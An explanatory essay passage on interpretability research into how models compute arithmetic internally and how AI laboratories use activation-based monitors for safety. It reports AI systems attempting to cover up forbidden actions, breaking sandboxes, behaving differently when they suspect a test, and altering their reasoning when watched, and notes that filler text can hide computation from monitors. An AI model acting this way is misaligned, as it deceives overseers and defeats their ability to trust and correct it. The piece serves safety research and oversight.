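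A model's ability to do arithmetic without writing out the steps doesn't imply a tendency to disguise its reasoning. A model that answers a seven-operation expression at once isn't hiding anything, since nobody asked for the steps. But the arithmetic results mean that, for short calculations, we can no longer safely assume a model used its written steps because it couldn't have managed without them. People who monitor models have to show by intervention that the steps matter, and they rarely have the time or access to do this for each answer.

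Filler text makes the reader's task even harder. Opus 4.5 did better with a count to 100, which suggests that text unrelated to a calculation can still give the model room to do one. A reader who skips such text as padding may miss the positions where the model does the calculation.

### From three-number sums to frontier systems

Nearly all the studies of how models handle precedence internally used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024. How well the results apply to the strongest systems varies from one result to another.

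The warnings about method generalize best to other models. A linear probe can itself add two stored numbers, whatever the model's size, and a test cannot show which order any model follows if left-to-right and tree order give the same intermediate result. The limits on attention also apply to any model in which each position receives information only from earlier ones.

Specific mechanisms carry over much less well. Llama-3-8B gets most A − B + C problems wrong, while Llama-3.1-8B gets nearly all of them right. If two versions of the same small model can differ that much, findings about layers 15 and 16 in Llama are weak evidence about a model many times larger with different training. Laboratories also keep the architecture of their best models private, and testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether interpretability techniques developed on open models apply to these private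 ones, though at least some probably do. For example, if a private model runs some of its layers repeatedly, as Huginn does, its layer count doesn't limit how many operations it can do in sequence before it writes a token.

Astral Codex Ten's September 2026 overview, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, describes how interpretability methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model reported different results, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague.

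The lens readings from Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that intermediate results appear in successive layers of larger models as well as small ones, but nobody has published a matched test of precedence on a model of that class.

Generalizing from arithmetic to other kinds of reasoning is a bigger leap. In 4 + 3 × 5, a researcher knows in advance that the candidates for the first result are 7 and 15, and can count both. When a model decides whether to report a fault in its own code, the researcher has no such list and no obvious equivalent of changing the 7 to an 8. Arithmetic is easier to study in that respect, but it may be harder in another, because it demands an exact value. A tool that can't distinguish 7 from 8 might still reliably detect whether a model is treating its task as a test.

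### What the laboratories rely on

The laboratories are now pursuing something close to that second possibility. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how models work. The team now picks problems that bear on safety and checks its progress on measurable tasks in current models. One reason for the change was an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. In that study, the simple method of adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

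Anthropic's own team has moved the same way. According to Lindsey, it used to focus on breaking models into parts and fully describing how they interact, but now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the team expects reading a model's outputs and chain of thought to catch fewer problems as more of the thinking happens internally, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. Another is that after several incidents of unwanted behaviour, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions, investigators needed to know what the model had been representing when it acted.

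Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is consistent with the arithmetic tests, since explanations too imprecise to establish the value of a bracketed expression can still be good enough to flag a conversation for a closer look.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November gave interpretability a similar role. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability research as part of the evidence, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice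 suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The argument for basing trust on a model's procedure is most persuasive here, because if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. This is less of a concern in arithmetic, where a model has no obvious reason to add differently in a test and a good record is therefore decent evidence about the next sum.

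Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is also investigating activation monitoring, which looks beyond visible reasoning, after finding that Astra sometimes reduces or alters its reasoning when it detects that it is being watched. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse model internals, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

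Goodfire is more optimistic than most about what such an analysis can find. Its researcher Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that neurons in large language models are far easier to understand than the field had assumed. He estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of those in Qwen3-32B have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately). In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions, the blogger thezvi calls the work an important update but finds no reason to think that interpretability will soon be solved. Research on arithmetic also gives reason for caution, because Nikankin and colleagues matched most of the important neurons in Llama-3-8B to simple rules without settling whether those neurons together amount to an algorithm. Similarly, if a model answers 35, labeling each of its neurons would not settle whether it added 4 and 3 first.
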